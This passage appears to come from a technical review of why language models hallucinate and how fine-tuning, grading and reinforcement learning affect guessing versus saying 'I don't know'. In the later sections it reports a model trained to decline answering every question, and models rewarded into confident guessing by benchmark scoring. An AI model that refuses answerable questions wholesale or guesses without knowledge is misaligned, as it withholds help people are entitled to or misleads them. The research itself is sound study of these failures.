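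These experiments are strong evidence that interference causes forgetting, but weaker evidence against the habit of guessing as a cause of hallucination. Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so their measure excludes questions the model could never answer. A model might keep every fact it had learned and still invent answers about things it has never come across, such as the opening date of a village school.

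Kaplan and colleagues argue that a habit of guessing should do equal damage whether the invented names are random identifiers or realistic, since the model is trained on unknown facts in both cases. But a habit can also depend on how closely a name resembles those in training. The network can easily confine guessing to random identifiers, while a name like Bergadena does not distinguish invented places from real ones. Gekhman and colleagues also found damage to other kinds of fact, which either guessing or interference could explain. Interference could spread from facts about places to facts about founders if their representations overlap, and the damage was weaker on these other kinds of fact than on the kinds used in training.

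A direct test of the guessing habit would let the model say "I don't know" and count how often it did so on questions it had never been able to answer, before and after it learned the invented facts. The trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues comes closest to this, and its results fit Schulman's account. Fine-tuning on unknown facts can therefore make a model get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly, and can also teach it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

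### Statistical difficulty and grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains hallucination as a result of pretraining, without assuming that any demonstrator knows more than the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version, with experiments on more recent models, in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The argument turns text generation into a yes-or-no test. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error, and suppose the training text has no errors at all. Half the items in the test come from the training distribution, and half are random members of E. The language model serves as a classifier: it accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The rate at which the model writes errors then satisfies

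$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where err_test is its error rate on the test. The factor of 2 comes from the false texts that the model accepts. It writes each of them with a probability above 1/|E|, but each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The term δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to all accepted texts. Minimising log loss tends to make it small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down together.

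Birthdays are an example of how this leads to hallucination. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model cannot tell which date is right if a person's birthday was missing from its training text. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in that text concern people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate how often further text would mention someone whose birthday had not appeared before. A calibrated pretrained model should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times in the training text.

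Here, as in the knowledge-gap account, a calibrated model that lacks a fact has to spread its probability over wrong answers, as happens in the village school example.

The two accounts differ on what unlimited data would do. Kalai and colleagues treat each text as permanently valid or permanently wrong, so in their account a perfect predictor of error-free text would never write a falsehood. But at the support desk, "Your refund went out on Tuesday" is true for one customer and false for the next, and a perfect predictor of those chat logs would still say it to the wrong people. The bound covers facts that more training text could supply, while the knowledge gap also covers facts that demonstrators never write down.

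Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding statements of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not remove most hallucinations, whereas Kang and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by adding them in fine-tuning. This apparent disagreement comes from where the statements appear. In Kalai and colleagues' proof about birthdays, whether a text contains an answer does not depend on what the model has learned, while Kang and colleagues put "I don't know" exactly where the model lacked the answer.

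*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also argues that later training has not solved the problem because of how benchmarks are scored. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only raise the score. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who choose between models by such scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

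Kalai and colleagues illustrate the incentive with four models and 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They added a check in which the model answered each question twice and declined to answer if the two disagreed. The table gives percentages of all questions. The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the paper's rounded scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
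|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and more than two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would penalise a developer for using it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the check raised the score of every model under every rule they tried. Under the one rule with no penalty for errors, the check selected the better of two answers instead of declining to answer.

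This shows that common scoring rules discourage a useful remedy, but not how much of today's hallucination they cause. The models in the Gekhman and Kang experiments learned to guess from their fine-tuning examples alone, without anyone selecting them for their leaderboard scores. Conversely, reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers could teach guessing without any demonstrator. The effects of grading and the knowledge gap can therefore add up.

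### Protecting what the model already knows

Some remedies protect known facts, and others change how a model responds when it lacks an answer. The simplest way to protect known facts is to leave unknown ones out of the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 followed this principle in their instruction tuning. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because a model learns unknown facts last, but it is harder when the model trains on many tasks whose accuracy peaks at different times.

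Filtering the fine-tuning data too strictly can lower accuracy. In the experiments with PaLM 2-S, a model trained only on "highly known" facts reached 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for one trained only on "maybe known" facts. The second model was better at recalling facts that the network knew less well, and did almost as well on the highly known ones.

If the model has to learn new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one epoch, save a frozen copy of it as the teacher, and continue training on both known and unknown facts with the loss

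$$\mathcal{L}=\text{log loss}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}})$$

The second term discourages changes to the model's predictions. They set λ to 1 and apply the term at every position in the training text, after adjusting both models' probabilities with a temperature of 0.5. The teacher has no extra information, unlike in the self-distillation experiments on reasoning described earlier, and the student does not write the training text, unlike in on-policy distillation.

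The table compares three methods with standard fine-tuning in the same experiment.

| Method | Held-out known facts answered correctly | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78% | 95% |
| Training only on known facts | 96% | None offered |
| Updating only the attention layers | 93% | 1% |
| Self-distillation | 91% | Within 1.5 points of standard |

With self-distillation, the drop from the peak was about 2 points instead of about 15. Methods that limit changes to the network's weights rather than its predictions left accuracy between 78% and 84%. A possible explanation, based on the simplified memory model, is that interference acts through the scores of possible answers. The KL term constrains these scores directly, while a limit on the total change in weights restricts harmful and harmless changes alike.

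Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses in which most facts appear only in passing. Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for training only the attention layers. The drop from standard fine-tuning was only 2.6 points when measured from the model before fine-tuning, so the harm on ordinary data may be modest. In a test of response quality scored by another model, the win rates were 52.3% for self-distillation, 50.5% for standard fine-tuning and 47.2% for attention-only training.

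None of these methods teaches a model to respond "I don't know". The teacher in self-distillation has learned only from examples that contain answers, so a student that stays close to it will also answer every question.

### Relabelling

Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and relabelled those questions with the answer "I don't know". With early stopping, the fine-tuned model answered 58.7% of test questions and was right on 61.8% of those. Without relabelling, it answered every question and was right on 43.0%.

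Wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% of all questions, while right answers fell from 43% to 36%. With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong answer, the average score rose from −0.14 to +0.14. Relabelling also made longer training less harmful. After 50 epochs, accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8%, although the share of questions answered had fallen slightly to 55.6%.

This is a larger reduction in wrong answers than methods that protect known facts could achieve on the same test, because 36% of the original questions were unknown to the model. The remaining errors show that it is hard for a model to learn which questions it can answer. The model was still wrong on more than a third of the questions it answered, and it declined some that it could have got right.

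The main obstacle is the work needed to make the labels. Sorting the data for PaLM 2-S took more than 15 million model answers, and the resulting labels apply only to that model. Long texts are harder still, because removing only the unfamiliar facts from a biography, for example, requires rewriting it.

### Rewarding a model for declining

Reinforcement learning avoids writing such labels by scoring the model's own answers. A common rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If q is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering beats declining when

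$$q-\lambda(1-q)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1 this gives the 50% threshold mentioned earlier, and with λ = 3 it gives 75%.

Kang and colleagues showed that the score for declining to answer controls whether a model guesses or declines on unfamiliar questions. They gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if declining also scored −3, and declined more often if declining scored 0.

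Several papers from 2026 try to make this kind of training reliable. *TIAR* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Wei and colleagues in which scoring correct answers, wrong answers and declining to answer separately cut hallucination rates by 19.1%. But *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer can lead a model to decline everything. A model that is right 30% of the time early in training averages −0.4 for answering and 0 for declining, so it may stop answering before it has learned which questions it can get right. The usual training algorithm compares several responses to the same question. Once all of them are "I don't know", they have the same score, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also proposes a fix for this kind of collapse.

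*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search for information, adjusts the reward for declining to each question. If the model has an estimated probability p of being right, declining earns 1 − p. On a question with p = 0.3, the model earns 0.7 for declining and an average of 0.3 for answering. With p = 0.8, answering is better. The model also incurs a penalty if it declines more often across a batch of questions than these estimates justify.

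A fixed penalty also gives the model only one confidence threshold, although a medical question may call for more caution than a pub quiz question. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) trains models to meet such targets and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

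For long answers, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for every true claim and −3 for every false one. Checking claims against reference text during training was too slow, so they trained a reward model to predict the scores. The reward model had knowledge gaps of its own. When it was trained on texts written by GPT-3.5, some high-scoring examples contained true claims that were unfamiliar to it, so it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. When it was trained on texts written by the Llama 2 model it was built on, unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so it learned to give them low scores.

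| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's texts | 64% | 80% |

The last method produced at least as many true claims as supervised fine-tuning, so it did not improve the percentages merely by making fewer claims. But it made answers about unfamiliar subjects vaguer. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy, while the model trained by reinforcement learning described a series of short films featuring puppets.
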